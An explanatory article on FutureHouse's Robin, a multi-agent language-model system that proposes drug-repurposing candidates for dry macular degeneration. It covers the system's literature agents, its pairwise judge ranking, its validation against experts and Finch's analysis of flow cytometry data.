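# Robin: FutureHouse's AI system for proposing drugs and analysing the laboratory tests that people run

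## What is Robin, and what was it asked to do?

Robin is a software system that uses large language models to plan biomedical experiments and analyse their results. A user gives it the name of a disease. Robin searches the scientific literature, proposes a laboratory test that imitates some part of the disease in cultured cells, and draws up a ranked list of drugs to try in that test. People choose drugs from the list, work out the detailed protocol, grow the cells, run the experiment and upload the data. Robin then analyses the data and uses the results to propose another round of drugs. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco, built the system and first described it in May 2025. FutureHouse demonstrated it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Robin's proposals led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use to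 treat glaucoma.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in the preprint *Robin* as the first of its kind "capable of fully automating the key intellectual steps of the scientific process". They also called the approach semi-autonomous in the same abstract, which is the safer description because Robin operates no laboratory equipment and people made several of the choices between its steps.

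### FutureHouse

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in 2023. Rodriques had started the Applied Biotechnology Laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, and White was a professor at the University of Rochester known for applying AI to chemistry, according to Semafor's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt to launch AI science moonshot*. Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, paid for most of FutureHouse's first two years. FutureHouse also lists Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation and the AI Safety Institute among its supporters.

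FutureHouse's stated goal is to build an "AI scientist", which it describes as part of a stack of layers. The bottom layer is tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Above the tools are assistants that each carry out one kind of scientific task, such as a literature search. The next layer is the AI scientist, which would repeatedly form hypotheses and revise them as data arrive, and at the top is a human who sets the question. FutureHouse says it will have succeeded when a person can give the system a scientific quest and the system comes up with hypotheses, conducts the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper.

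By the spring of 2025 FutureHouse had assistants called Crow, Falcon and Owl for literature work, Phoenix for planning chemical syntheses and Finch for data analysis, according to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), the announcement that went with the preprint. Robin links Crow, Falcon and Finch in a loop. Because people still conduct the experiments, it does not meet FutureHouse's own test for an AI scientist. FutureHouse's founders have since called it an AI scientist nonetheless.

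### Agents, and systems of several agents

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, while an agent can also act. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. An agent built on a language model consists of the model and a "harness". The harness is ordinary computer code that writes the model's prompts, runs any tool the model selects (such as a search engine or a program), returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished.

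FutureHouse has a more formal version. Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, describe the software framework that Robin uses to create and call its agents. They treat an agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of someone making decisions in surroundings that they can only partly see, with the added condition that everything observed and every action taken must be text. In the simplest case the agent keeps a record $\xi_t$ of all its earlier observations and actions, and its next action is a random draw from the probabilities that the language model assigns given that record:

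$$a_t \sim p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\cdot \mid \xi_t)$$

When an agent writes code, the full state of its surroundings includes the computer's files, software versions and hardware, but the agent receives only the message that the code prints when it runs. If that message reports an error, the agent can try again, which a single answer from a language model does not allow. One drawback of drawing the agent's actions at random is that two runs on identical data can differ at an early step and end with different results. One complete run is called a *trajectory*, and it matters, especially in data analysis, whether a result comes from one trajectory or many.

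A multi-agent system divides a job among several agents with different specialities. In Robin, Crow writes short literature reports, Falcon writes long ones, Finch analyses data, and the surrounding program passes the output of each step to the next. The rheumatology review *From chat to act* describes more elaborate systems, in which agents negotiate with each other, resolve conflicts and sometimes compete. Ghareeb and colleagues at first let a language model decide which tool to call and when, but it almost always called them in the same order, so they rewrote Robin as a fixed sequence in a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The experiments used the earlier, freer version, but by this account the two behaved much alike. FutureHouse released the fixed version, in which agents work within some of the steps, and Rodriques and colleagues presented its simplicity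 as a strength when they described "an interpretable workflow of only three agents".

### Why look for new uses of old drugs?

Drug repurposing means finding another disease that an existing drug can treat. It is attractive in practice because much of the safety work is already done if people take the drug. Ghareeb and colleagues had another reason for pursuing it. They argued that drug development moves only as fast as experts can read and absorb the literature, and that the facts pointing to a new use have often been in print for years before anyone puts them together.

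Their main example is dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks BRAF, an enzyme that drives cell growth and is mutated in several cancers. Researchers understood this action well by 2010, but it took another ten years for anyone to find that the drug also protects hearing. They found it by screening, which means testing large numbers of compounds without a prior theory of which would work. Yet the protection follows directly from blocking BRAF. A 2008 paper that Ghareeb and colleagues cite had reported that ERK, a signalling protein that BRAF helps to switch on, promotes the death of the ear's sensory hair cells after damage. Anyone who combined that finding with what was known about the drug in 2010 could have guessed at the link. Ghareeb and colleagues also list lags of 22 years for ketamine as a treatment for depression, 13 for the schizophrenia drug KarXT and 5 for leucovorin, a form of folate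 that doctors have tried in autism.

A language model trained on text from many fields looks like a good tool for spotting such connections. But in all the examples, the connection turned out to be right, or at least promising (the two dabrafenib studies that the preprint cites for hearing protection used mice). The literature must also contain many plausible links that lead nowhere, and we can't tell how many from a list of successes. The laboratory test presumably matters so much to Robin's design because reading easily supplies candidates, most of which have to be ruled out.

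In the Robin study, "repurposing" also covers a wider range of compounds than the word suggests. FutureHouse instructed the language model to propose commercially available compounds, with catalogue numbers where possible, so that a laboratory could order them and start. Some of the resulting candidates, including ripasudil, are medicines that patients have used for years. Others are research chemicals that no doctor prescribes, so the argument that a repurposed drug's safety is already known does not apply to them.

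### The disease and the cells

Age-related macular degeneration damages the macula, the small central area of the retina that people use for reading and recognising faces. In the wet form, new blood vessels grow under the retina and leak. In the dry form, central vision fades slowly as the tissue deteriorates without this vessel growth. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the dry form as the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries, with few treatments available. They report that 1.5 million people in the United States have sight-threatening dry disease, and that 600,000 are legally blind from either form of the disease. They expect the number of blind people to almost triple by 2050 as the population ages, but the forecast they cite dates from 2009.

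Robin settled on the biology of the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a single layer of cells behind the retina that keeps the light-sensing cells alive. The light-sensing cells continually renew their outer segments, the tips that catch light, and the RPE cells engulf and digest the old material they shed. This way of taking in and breaking down particles is called phagocytosis, and some immune cells deal with bacteria in much the same way.

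If RPE cells clear less of this waste, it may build up, harm the RPE and eventually starve the light-sensing cells that depend on it. Ghareeb and colleagues cite studies in which phagocytosis by RPE cells weakened with normal ageing, and more so in people with macular degeneration. These findings make phagocytosis a reasonable target for a drug, but they don't show whether poor clearance causes the disease or results from it. If it is a result, a drug that improves clearance would probably help patients much less.

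To swallow a particle, a cell has to push its outer membrane up and around it in the shape of a cup. It does this by rearranging actin, the protein filaments that form much of its internal skeleton. Rho kinase (ROCK) is an enzyme that helps to control those filaments, and a drug that blocks it is called a ROCK inhibitor. Two ROCK inhibitors come up repeatedly in the Robin study, the laboratory compound Y-27632 and the glaucoma drug ripasudil. Earlier work that Ghareeb and colleagues cite had found that Y-27632 helps cells to form the cup.

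The user gave Robin only the name of the disease. Based on its literature search, Robin selected RPE phagocytosis as the process to improve and ROCK inhibitors as one way to improve it.

### Once around the cycle

Robin begins by writing general questions about the disease, which Crow answers from the literature. From the answers, Robin drafts ten possible disease mechanisms, each with a test in cultured cells, and a language model acting as judge compares the proposals in pairs to select the best one. Robin then uses further reading to propose thirty candidate drugs. Falcon writes a long report on each, and the judge ranks them. Scientists review the ranking, choose which drugs to test, run the test and upload the measurements, specifying the type of analysis they want. Finch carries out the analysis. Robin draws conclusions from it, can suggest a follow-up experiment, and uses what it has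 learned to propose a new list of drugs. People in the field call this "lab in the loop". For dry macular degeneration, the first round identified Y-27632, a follow-up experiment measured which genes that compound made more or less active in the cells, and the second round identified ripasudil. The cycle continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate.

### From preprint to *Nature*

FutureHouse released the preprint on 19 May 2025 and announced it the next day. According to Rodriques and colleagues, a small team took Robin from first idea to submitted paper in two and a half months. They promised the code, the data and full agent trajectories for 27 May, and later amended the announcement to say that the code and example trajectories were available.

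The code is released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and comes with example runs for ten other diseases, including glaucoma, coeliac disease and chronic kidney disease. FutureHouse included these partly so that users could see the "typical errors" in Robin's output. But the code does not contain the whole system. According to the setup instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *Robin* reproduces, users need a FutureHouse access key for Crow and Falcon, which ran on FutureHouse's own platform. Finch was open only to people admitted to a closed trial, so other users could generate hypotheses but could not repeat the data analysis with the same agent.

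In November 2025, Rodriques and White (2025) introduced a commercial spinout in *Announcing Edison Scientific* to develop and sell the technology, while FutureHouse continued as a nonprofit for basic biology. On the same day, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) presented a successor system in *Kosmos* and referred to Robin as "our previous AI Scientist".

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 19 May 2026, exactly a year after the preprint, alongside a paper on Co-Scientist, a comparable system from Google DeepMind. The tone had shifted somewhat. In the 2025 announcement, Rodriques and colleagues called the study's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that both teams emphasised that their systems are meant to work with researchers and that a scientist would always be in the loop. The author list also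 grew from ten names to fourteen, according to the reference in the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026). The new authors include Silvia Finnemann, whose earlier research on Rho kinase and phagocytosis in RPE cells the preprint had cited.

Some numbers also changed between the preprint and the *Nature* paper. The preprint's headline figure for ripasudil was a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis. The *Nature* paper gives 1.89-fold in a passage that *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (Clinical Laboratory International, 2026) quotes.

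Rodriques and colleagues point to two additions in an update of the same day, and Ghareeb (2026) mentions the same two in *Robin*, a short note for Edison Scientific. The first is a set of tests in primary human RPE stem cells, meaning cells taken directly from donated tissue. The preprint's experiments instead used ARPE-19, a line of human RPE cells that laboratories have kept growing in culture for decades. The second is a proposal to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental compound that acts on a protein of the body's internal clock and that nobody has yet given to humans. KL001 was already on the preprint's list of compounds, at a concentration of 50 micromolar, but Ghareeb and colleagues did not discuss it in the main text in 2025.

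## How does Robin get from the name of a disease to a ranked list of drugs?

Robin goes through much the same routine twice, first to propose laboratory tests for the disease and then to propose drugs to try in the top-ranked test. Each time, it writes research questions about the disease, sends them to Crow, turns Crow's answers into proposals, obtains a report on each proposal and ranks the reports.

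Robin uses two commercial language models, both from early 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini drafts the questions and the proposals, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the reports to produce the ranking. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article about the version published in *Nature*, gives the same two models and the same numbers of proposals, so peer review seems to have left the outline of the design unchanged. Ghareeb and colleagues don't explain why they chose these models, but using one company's model to judge proposals written by another's may reduce the risk that the judging model favours text because it resembles its own.

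### From a disease to a laboratory test

FutureHouse wrote the prompts as templates, with blanks for the name of the disease and the number of items to produce. The opening prompt gives o4-mini the role of a biomedical research strategist and has it write a list of literature queries, each more than 30 words long so that it is broad. According to the prompt, a team of 20 scientists will research the queries in depth, but they actually go to Crow. Some queries must cover the biochemistry of the disease and others laboratory tests for it, but none may be about specific drugs. Presumably this stops the model from settling on a drug early and designing the test around it.

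For dry macular degeneration, this first round of reading covered 151 papers. o4-mini then received Crow's answers in its prompt and wrote ten proposals, each pairing a possible disease mechanism with a test in cultured cells. FutureHouse instructed it to favour tests that are simple, quick to read and biologically relevant, and that directly measure how well the cells function. These preferences are sensible for a laboratory that wants answers within days, but they narrow the range of mechanisms considered for a disease that takes years to develop, because slow damage is hard to reproduce in a quick test. Phagocytosis fits the instructions well because cells take up particles within hours.

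Each of the ten proposals then went back to Crow, which wrote an evaluation under four headings: what the test measures and in which cells, the evidence that the mechanism matters in the disease, earlier uses of the test in drug discovery, and its strengths and weaknesses. The prompt calls for the evidence section to make "a compelling argument" that the mechanism is central to the disease, so that section is advocacy, and doubts are left to the last one. All ten proposals get the same treatment, so some of the bias should cancel out when the judge compares them, but Crow still has more material to support a mechanism with a large literature.

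Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared the ten reports in all 45 possible pairs. It was prompted to act as an experienced member of a drug development committee, go by the evidence and ignore persuasive wording. The preference for simple and fast tests appeared again here, so it affected both the proposals o4-mini wrote and Claude's choices between them. For each pair, Claude had to return an analysis, its reasoning, a winner and a loser in a fixed format that the surrounding program could read.

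The winning proposal was to look for drugs that increase phagocytosis in RPE cells. Robin suggested measuring this in either cells from patients or the ARPE-19 cell line, using flow cytometry, which records the fluorescence of individual cells as they pass a laser. The other nine mechanisms were dropped and every later step built on the winner, so these 45 comparisons determined what kind of drug could do well in the rest of the run.

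### From the test to thirty drugs

In the second stage, o4-mini first condenses the winning test into a research goal, a short statement of what kind of compound to look for. It then writes a new list of queries, twice as long as the first, with half about existing and experimental treatments and half about the biology of the disease. This time FutureHouse wanted evidence about drugs: whether they act on a process that goes wrong in patients, whether they have worked in patients' cells or in close models of the disease, whether they hit their intended target, how safe they are and whether they reach the right tissue. Crow's search for the dry macular degeneration run covered about 400 papers.

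From this material, o4-mini proposed thirty candidates, each with a hypothesis about the drug's molecular and cellular effects and a longer passage of reasoning. Each candidate had to be already on sale and a single substance, with no special formulation or method of delivery. The prompts also called for drugs with strong supporting evidence, ideally from humans, that nobody had yet tested against the disease. Strong evidence is harder to find for an untested use, but a drug can meet both requirements if its evidence comes from a related disease, or from the relevant type of cell in a different context.

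Y-27632, the ROCK inhibitor in Robin's first round of candidates, is an example of this. When Ghareeb and colleagues looked for the source of the idea, they found only one relevant paper among the several hundred in the literature search. It reported that the compound improved uptake in human donor RPE cells that had been poor at phagocytosis. If the search had missed that paper, Robin might never have proposed a ROCK inhibitor, though o4-mini may also have learned the connection during training.

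Falcon next wrote a long report on each candidate. It had to cover the compound's origin and class, its medical history (including any use against the disease in question), its mechanism in full molecular detail, its expected effect in the chosen test, and its overall strengths and weaknesses. If a drug acts on a particular protein, the section on expected effect should cite evidence that the cells in the test make that protein, because the drug can't work there without its target.

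The judge's instructions for ranking drugs are much longer than those for ranking tests. Supporting evidence has the highest priority, and known failures of the drug or its class count heavily against it. The next priorities are a clear and direct mechanism, a good safety record, and a feasible experiment with a drug that can reach its target. Novelty comes last, and the judge may reward it only where the science is plausible and the safety outlook reasonable. Claude, as the judge, therefore has instructions to prefer the well-supported drugs among the new ideas that o4-mini is asked to propose. In practice this should favour repurposing well-studied compounds for slightly unfamiliar uses.

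The judge also has to weigh both the chance that the experiment will work and the chance that the drug will become a treatment. One can be high when the other is low. Y-27632 ranked near the top even though it is a research chemical without established clinical safety, which counts in a drug's favour under the prompt.

Ghareeb and colleagues chose the top five candidates in the ranking for testing. These were exendin-4, a peptide whose synthetic form doctors prescribe for diabetes; fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug; MFGE8, a natural protein that helps cells to recognise material they should engulf; Y-27632; and a combination of two compounds, AICAR and TUDCA. The published prompt forbids combinations, so either the model ignored the rule or someone put two separate candidates together. Ghareeb and colleagues don't explain which in the preprint. Rodriques and colleagues wrote in their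 announcement that the laboratory tested ten candidates in the first round, whereas the preprint lists five.

### How Crow and Falcon find and cite papers

FutureHouse built both literature agents on an earlier program, PaperQA2. Falcon can also search specialist databases such as Open Targets, which links genes and drugs to diseases (White, Rodriques and colleagues, *FutureHouse Platform*, 2025).

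A language model that answers from memory may state things that no paper supports. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and puts them into the prompt, and the model answers from those. The hard part is finding the right passage among millions of papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced PaperQA2, an agent that can search, look at what it has found and search again before it answers.

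The agent begins by composing a keyword search, with a range of years if it likes. A service such as Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, returns a list of candidates, twelve by default. PaperQA2 fetches the full text of those it has access to and skips the rest, so a crucial paper behind a paywall may simply go unread. It cuts each text into overlapping passages and converts every passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The question gets an embedding too. PaperQA2 treats the lists as vectors and measures how close a question $q$ is to a passage $c$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

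$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. PaperQA2 keeps the 30 closest passages.

This kind of closeness is a rough guide to relevance. A passage about Rho kinase in the heart will probably be close to a question about Rho kinase in the retina, but may be useless for answering it. A language model therefore reads each of the 30 passages alongside the question, summarises the relevant parts and scores the passage's relevance out of ten. The passages are about 2,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the summaries 200 to 400, so fifteen summaries take up about as much of the final prompt as two raw passages would. When Skarlinski and colleagues removed this step, accuracy fell significantly. When weaker models wrote the summaries, the results were worse than with no summaries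 at all.

If a passage scores eight or more, the agent can also look up the papers that its source cites and later papers that cite its source. When several papers have passages that score this high, PaperQA2 adds a connected paper only if at least a third of them are linked to it by citation, and it adds at most twelve connected papers.

A model writes the answer from the best summaries, each of which comes with a key that identifies the paper and the pages. The model has to put a key after each part of the answer, may use only the keys it has received, and should reply that it cannot answer if the evidence is too thin. These rules make invented references unlikely, but they can't ensure that the cited paper supports the sentence before its key.

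### How accurate are the reports?

Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about details that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. Each question has an option for insufficient information, which PaperQA2 chose 21.9% of the time. It answered 66.0% of all the questions correctly, and 85.2% of those it attempted. The people in the comparison group all had doctorates in biology or a related science or were studying for one. They had about a week, could use any online tool except AI, and were paid more for higher scores. They answered 67.7% of all the questions correctly, and 73.8% of those they attempted. The two overall scores are statistically indistinguishable, but PaperQA2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted because it declined to answer when the evidence was missing, while people more often guessed.

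Looking up one fact is much easier than the job that Robin gives to Falcon, but another test in the same paper comes closer to it. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about 240 human genes. Experts then checked a sample of statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia articles, mixed together without labels. The cited sources supported 86.1% of PaperQA2's cited statements, compared with 71.2% of Wikipedia's. About one in seven of PaperQA2's cited statements therefore lacked proper support. In roughly half of those cases, the text contradicted its sources or went beyond them. In most of the others, the statement was probably true but the citation was wrong or too vague.

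Falcon's reports may have been better or worse than this, since they came from a later version of the program and dealt with drugs. At a similar rate, thirty long reports would contain many unsupported claims. The judge would be unlikely to detect them, because it is instructed to use only the evidence it is given and cannot look anything up.

Writing a report on a drug also requires weighing the evidence for and against it. Skarlinski and colleagues gave PaperQA2 the similar task of deciding whether the literature contradicts a given claim. Experts who read the same passages agreed with each other on about 76% of the claims and with PaperQA2 on only 60%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspected that PaperQA2's overconfidence explained most of the gap.

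### What has replaced PaperQA2

The 2024 measurements come from an older version of the agent, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo. FutureHouse had changed the program by the time it built Robin. Rodriques and Skarlinski (2025), in *PaperQA2 achieves SOTA performance on RAG-QA Arena's science benchmark*, mention added support for more language models and a way to search clinical trials.

PaperQA3 followed on 18 February 2026. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new version reads figures and tables as well as text, whereas PaperQA2 could use only the text of a paper. This probably matters a good deal for a system like Robin, because much of the evidence in cell biology is in plots and images, and an agent that reads only text has to rely on written descriptions of them. PaperQA3 also checks whether a paper has been retracted and whether its journal is predatory,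 meaning that it publishes almost anything for a fee. White and colleagues report accuracy gains of 15% to 45% over PaperQA2 on parts of LABBench2, a collection of biology research tasks that Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LABBench2*. Several people worked on both PaperQA3 and LABBench2.

Edison Scientific, FutureHouse's commercial spinout, retired the text-only version on the day of the release, according to the company's *Agents*. Crow's name has also changed. Rodriques (2026), in *Building AI-Native Biopharma*, calls it Edison's Literature agent, and *Put the Lab in the Loop* uses the same name for Falcon. Anyone who runs Robin's workflow with the current agent should therefore expect different reports, and perhaps different drugs, from those of 2025.

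Reading figures remains harder than reading text. A 2026 conference abstract, *A Multimodal Literature Agent as Substrate for Autonomous Biology Research*, describes an agent that scored 88.6% on LitQA3, the text-based literature questions in LABBench2, and 62.5% on the questions about figures. Both were the best publicly reported scores.

### How the tournament turns comparisons into a ranking

Robin ranks drugs by having a model compare them two at a time. This forces the model to choose, whereas a model asked to score thirty drugs from one to ten tends to give a lot of sevens and eights. Pairwise comparison takes more judgements, because $n$ proposals make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Robin compares every pair when there are 25 proposals or fewer, which is at most 300 pairs. With more proposals, it draws 300 pairs at random. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so the model compared about 69% of them, and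 each drug took part in 20 comparisons on average.

To get from these results to a ranking, Robin uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives each proposal $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

Only the ratios between strengths matter, since multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the probabilities. The model is closely related to the Elo ratings used to rank chess players, according to the documentation for *choix*, a software library for fitting such models.

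Suppose drug A beats drug B in three of four comparisons, and B beats drug C in three of four. The model fits these results exactly with strengths of 9 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, since each drug is then three times as strong as the next. Although A and C were never compared, the model predicts that A would beat C with probability $9/(9+1)$, or 90%.

Ranking the drugs by number of wins would wrongly put B first, with four wins to A's three, only because B took part in twice as many comparisons. Ranking by percentage of wins would put A first, but percentages can mislead too. If a drug D met only C and beat it three times out of four, it would have the same winning percentage as A, even though all its wins came against the weakest drug in the group. The model would give D a strength of 3, equal to B's and a third of A's.

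Now suppose that every pair meets equally often. In that case the model produces the same order as a simple count of wins. To see why, write $w_i$ for the total wins of proposal $i$ and $n_{ij}$ for the number of times that $i$ and $j$ meet. The best-fitting strengths (those that make the observed results most probable) satisfy

$$w_i=\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

for every proposal. In words, the number of wins that the model expects for each proposal equals the number it actually had. If all the $n_{ij}$ are the same and A is stronger than B, then A has a better chance than B against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against B itself. A's expected wins must therefore exceed B's, and so must its actual wins. Greater strength and more wins always go together.

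Counting wins would have ranked the ten laboratory tests in the same order as the formula, because the judge compared all 45 pairs. The formula helped only with the thirty drugs. Their pairs were drawn at random, so some drugs were compared more often than others, and some were compared with stronger candidates.

The model places every proposal on a single scale, so it can't represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle could easily happen when one drug has better evidence, another is safer and a third has a clearer mechanism. The model also has no best finite strength for a proposal that wins every comparison, because the fit keeps improving as that strength rises. Software usually deals with this by pulling all the strengths slightly towards each other.

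A more practical limit is that the scores are relative. The judge must pick a winner from every pair, so even thirty bad ideas would produce a top five. The scores don't show whether the best candidate is worth testing in a laboratory.

### Does the judge agree with experts?

Ghareeb and colleagues wanted the judge to choose as a human expert would. They had specialists compare pairs of Robin's drug proposals, then used another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write the judge's instructions from the results. The instructions put evidence first and novelty last, an order of priorities that Gemini inferred from the experts' choices.

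The researchers then compared the judge's ranking with the experts'. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, which the researchers describe as more than double what chance would give. That is consistent with a list of thirty drugs, from which two random selections of ten would share 3.3 on average.

How much this proves depends on whether the expert choices used to write the prompt were also used in the test. If they were, the judge was partly repeating preferences it had already been given, and the result is weaker evidence of how it handles new drugs. The normal safeguard is to keep some comparisons back and test only on those. Ghareeb and colleagues don't report in the preprint whether they did this. The problem may be mild, because a prompt of general principles leaves less room for memorising individual answers than training a model on them would.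 Still, 7.25 is best read as an upper estimate until someone repeats the test on new proposals, preferably for another disease.

Ghareeb and colleagues also checked consistency by presenting the same pairs more than once. The judge repeated its choice in 88% of cases and the experts in 61%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the experts were not far above chance. To put this in more familiar terms, suppose that every pair is equally difficult and that a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$. They repeat themselves whenever they pick the favourite twice or the other drug twice:

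$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.61$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.73 for an expert and, on the same assumption, about 0.94 for the judge. An expert would therefore differ from their usual opinion about one time in four, and the judge about one time in sixteen.

The experts' low score is a reason to use a model, since a judge that changes its mind less often needs fewer comparisons to produce a stable list. But it also means that the model was checked against an inconsistent standard. The experts' top ten may still be fairly reliable, because chance errors tend to average out over many comparisons. Consistency alone doesn't show that a judge is good, since one that always picked the drug whose name came first in the alphabet would be perfectly consistent.

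Even if the judge agreed perfectly with experts, it might not be able to tell which drugs work, because experts also choose badly and most drugs that look promising to them later fail. A direct test would compare how well drugs from the top and bottom of the list perform in the same experiment, run by people who don't know which are which. Ghareeb and colleagues report no such comparison. One or two successes near the top of the list can't show that the ranking helped, because nobody knows how many of the other candidates would also have worked.

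The check also covers only half of the workflow. The experts compared drugs, but the judge uses a separate prompt to choose the laboratory test, and no validation of that prompt is reported. The choice of test influences the result more than any single comparison between drugs. An expert in retinal disease might well have preferred one of the nine mechanisms that ranked below phagocytosis, and the agreement figure doesn't measure that kind of disagreement.

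### Why a fixed notebook replaced the free-running agent

The free-running agent hardly ever varied the order of its steps, so Ghareeb and colleagues expected a fixed notebook to be more stable and easier to use. Little seems to have been lost, because the agent had hardly anything to decide. Robin can't rank reports before Falcon has written them, and Falcon can't write about drugs that o4-mini hasn't proposed. Each decision also brought a chance of error, such as skipping a step or stopping early. Ghareeb and colleagues base their claim that the two versions behave alike on what they observed while using the system, and they give no side-by-side comparison of the drugs each proposes.

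Literature search, by contrast, works better when an agent can adapt as it goes. Skarlinski and colleagues tested a version of PaperQA2 that always searched once, gathered evidence and answered, and it was significantly less accurate than the agent. They attributed this to the agent's ability to change its keywords after seeing how many relevant papers it had found. Nobody can know in advance how useful a search will be, and a fixed program can't react to the results. The released Robin always follows the same sequence of steps, but Crow and Falcon still decide how to search within it.

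The right balance between a fixed workflow and letting the model choose its own steps may shift as models improve. White and colleagues found that newer models no longer needed a tightly constrained loop, so they removed many of the restrictions in PaperQA3 and let the model inspect documents and decide when to answer. Robin's fixed notebook can't return to an earlier step unless a person intervenes. A future version might benefit from being able to do so, for example to choose another laboratory test when the search for drugs turns up nothing convincing.

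A fixed sequence gives people a record they can follow. Each run saves Crow's answers, the report on every proposal, the result of every pairwise comparison and the final strengths. A scientist who doubts that a drug belongs in the top five can look up which candidates it beat and read the reports given to the judge. In the instructions for the code, Ghareeb and colleagues explain how users can change the number of queries, tests and drugs, or replace o4-mini with another model.

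## How does Robin analyse the data that come back from the laboratory?

Scientists upload their measurements with a prompt, and Finch analyses them. Robin bases its next list of drugs on the results, so a mistake in the analysis can misdirect the whole following round.

### Finch and its notebook

Finch works in a Jupyter notebook and has only two tools. It uses edit_cell to select, change and run a block of code in the notebook, and submit_answer to submit its conclusion and end the run. Finch has to write code for everything else, including opening the data files, calculating the statistics and drawing the plots.

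The notebook runs inside a container, a sealed software environment that is identical at the start of every run, so differences between runs can't come from the starting software. FutureHouse installed biology software in the container for the programming languages Python and R and for Bash, which controls the computer through typed commands. Finch can install more if it needs to.

Finch follows a method called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* explains that ReAct adds a step of explicit thinking to an agent's usual cycle of acting and observing. Finch might begin by reasoning that it needs to know what a data file contains, then run code to list the columns and read the output. The finished notebook contains the code and its output, so a scientist can inspect each step and run it again.

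Ghareeb and colleagues don't name the language model behind Finch in the preprint, which makes it harder to compare Finch's performance with that of other agents. At first, outside users could get Finch only through a closed trial, but *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that it is now available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### Deciding which events are cells

In Robin's flow cytometry experiments, the researchers gave RPE cells pHrodo beads, which glow only in acidic surroundings such as the compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. A brighter cell has therefore taken up more beads. But the instrument records an "event" whenever anything crosses the laser, and many events are not healthy single cells. Analysts exclude these events by drawing boundaries on plots of the data, a step called gating.

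Finch first removed debris, using two measurements of scattered light. Forward scatter depends mostly on a particle's size and side scatter on its internal structure, so together they usually distinguish cell fragments from whole cells. It then removed clumps, because two cells stuck together would count as one very bright cell. A clump takes longer than a single cell to cross the laser, so its pulse of light has a larger area relative to its height. Finally, Finch removed dead cells, which light up because they let in DAPI, a dye that binds to DNA. Healthy cells mostly keep the dye out.

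For the first of these gates, Finch generally used an R package called flowMeans, which applies k-means clustering. This method divides the events into $k$ groups, $C_1$ to $C_k$, so that each event is as close as possible to the centre of its group. If $x$ is an event's position on the plot and $\mu_j$ is the centre of group $j$, the method looks for the groups that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

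Finch then picked the group most likely to contain the main population of cells. For the later gates, it drew scatter plots and looked at them to place the boundaries.

Two competent analysts can gate the same data differently because the populations overlap. A small or damaged cell can look like a large piece of debris, so a strict gate removes some real cells and a loose one includes some debris. Suppose a control well contains 900 live cells with an average brightness of 100, and 100 pieces of debris with a brightness of 10. In another well, a slightly toxic drug has left 600 live cells with an average brightness of 200, and 400 pieces of debris. An analyst who removes all the debris will find that the drug doubled the signal. One who keeps it all will get averages of 91 and 124, only a 1.36-fold increase. Unwanted events that are bright, as clumps tend to be, can instead exaggerate the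 increase.

Placing gates by eye may be particularly hard for an agent. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents built on newer models than Robin's analyse fly behaviour. The agents sometimes plotted their intermediate results to check them, but they mostly misread the plots or failed to act on them properly. They struggled most when they had no fixed criterion and had to judge for themselves whether a solution was good enough, which is largely what gating requires.

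### What the researchers told Finch to do

The flow cytometry prompt that Ghareeb and colleagues published is about 260 words long and gives Finch detailed instructions for analysing data from three plastic plates, each with 96 small wells. Finch has to match each well to its drug using a separate file, and the researchers named the software library it should use to read the data.

They also chose the well for setting the gates. It contained cells, beads, DAPI and DMSO (the solvent that carries the drugs), but no drug. This was sensible because a drug might change the cells' size or shape, and gates fitted to those cells could then exclude normal ones. Finch had to remove all the debris without being too strict about clumps, and check that the gates kept a similar percentage of events in two other control wells.

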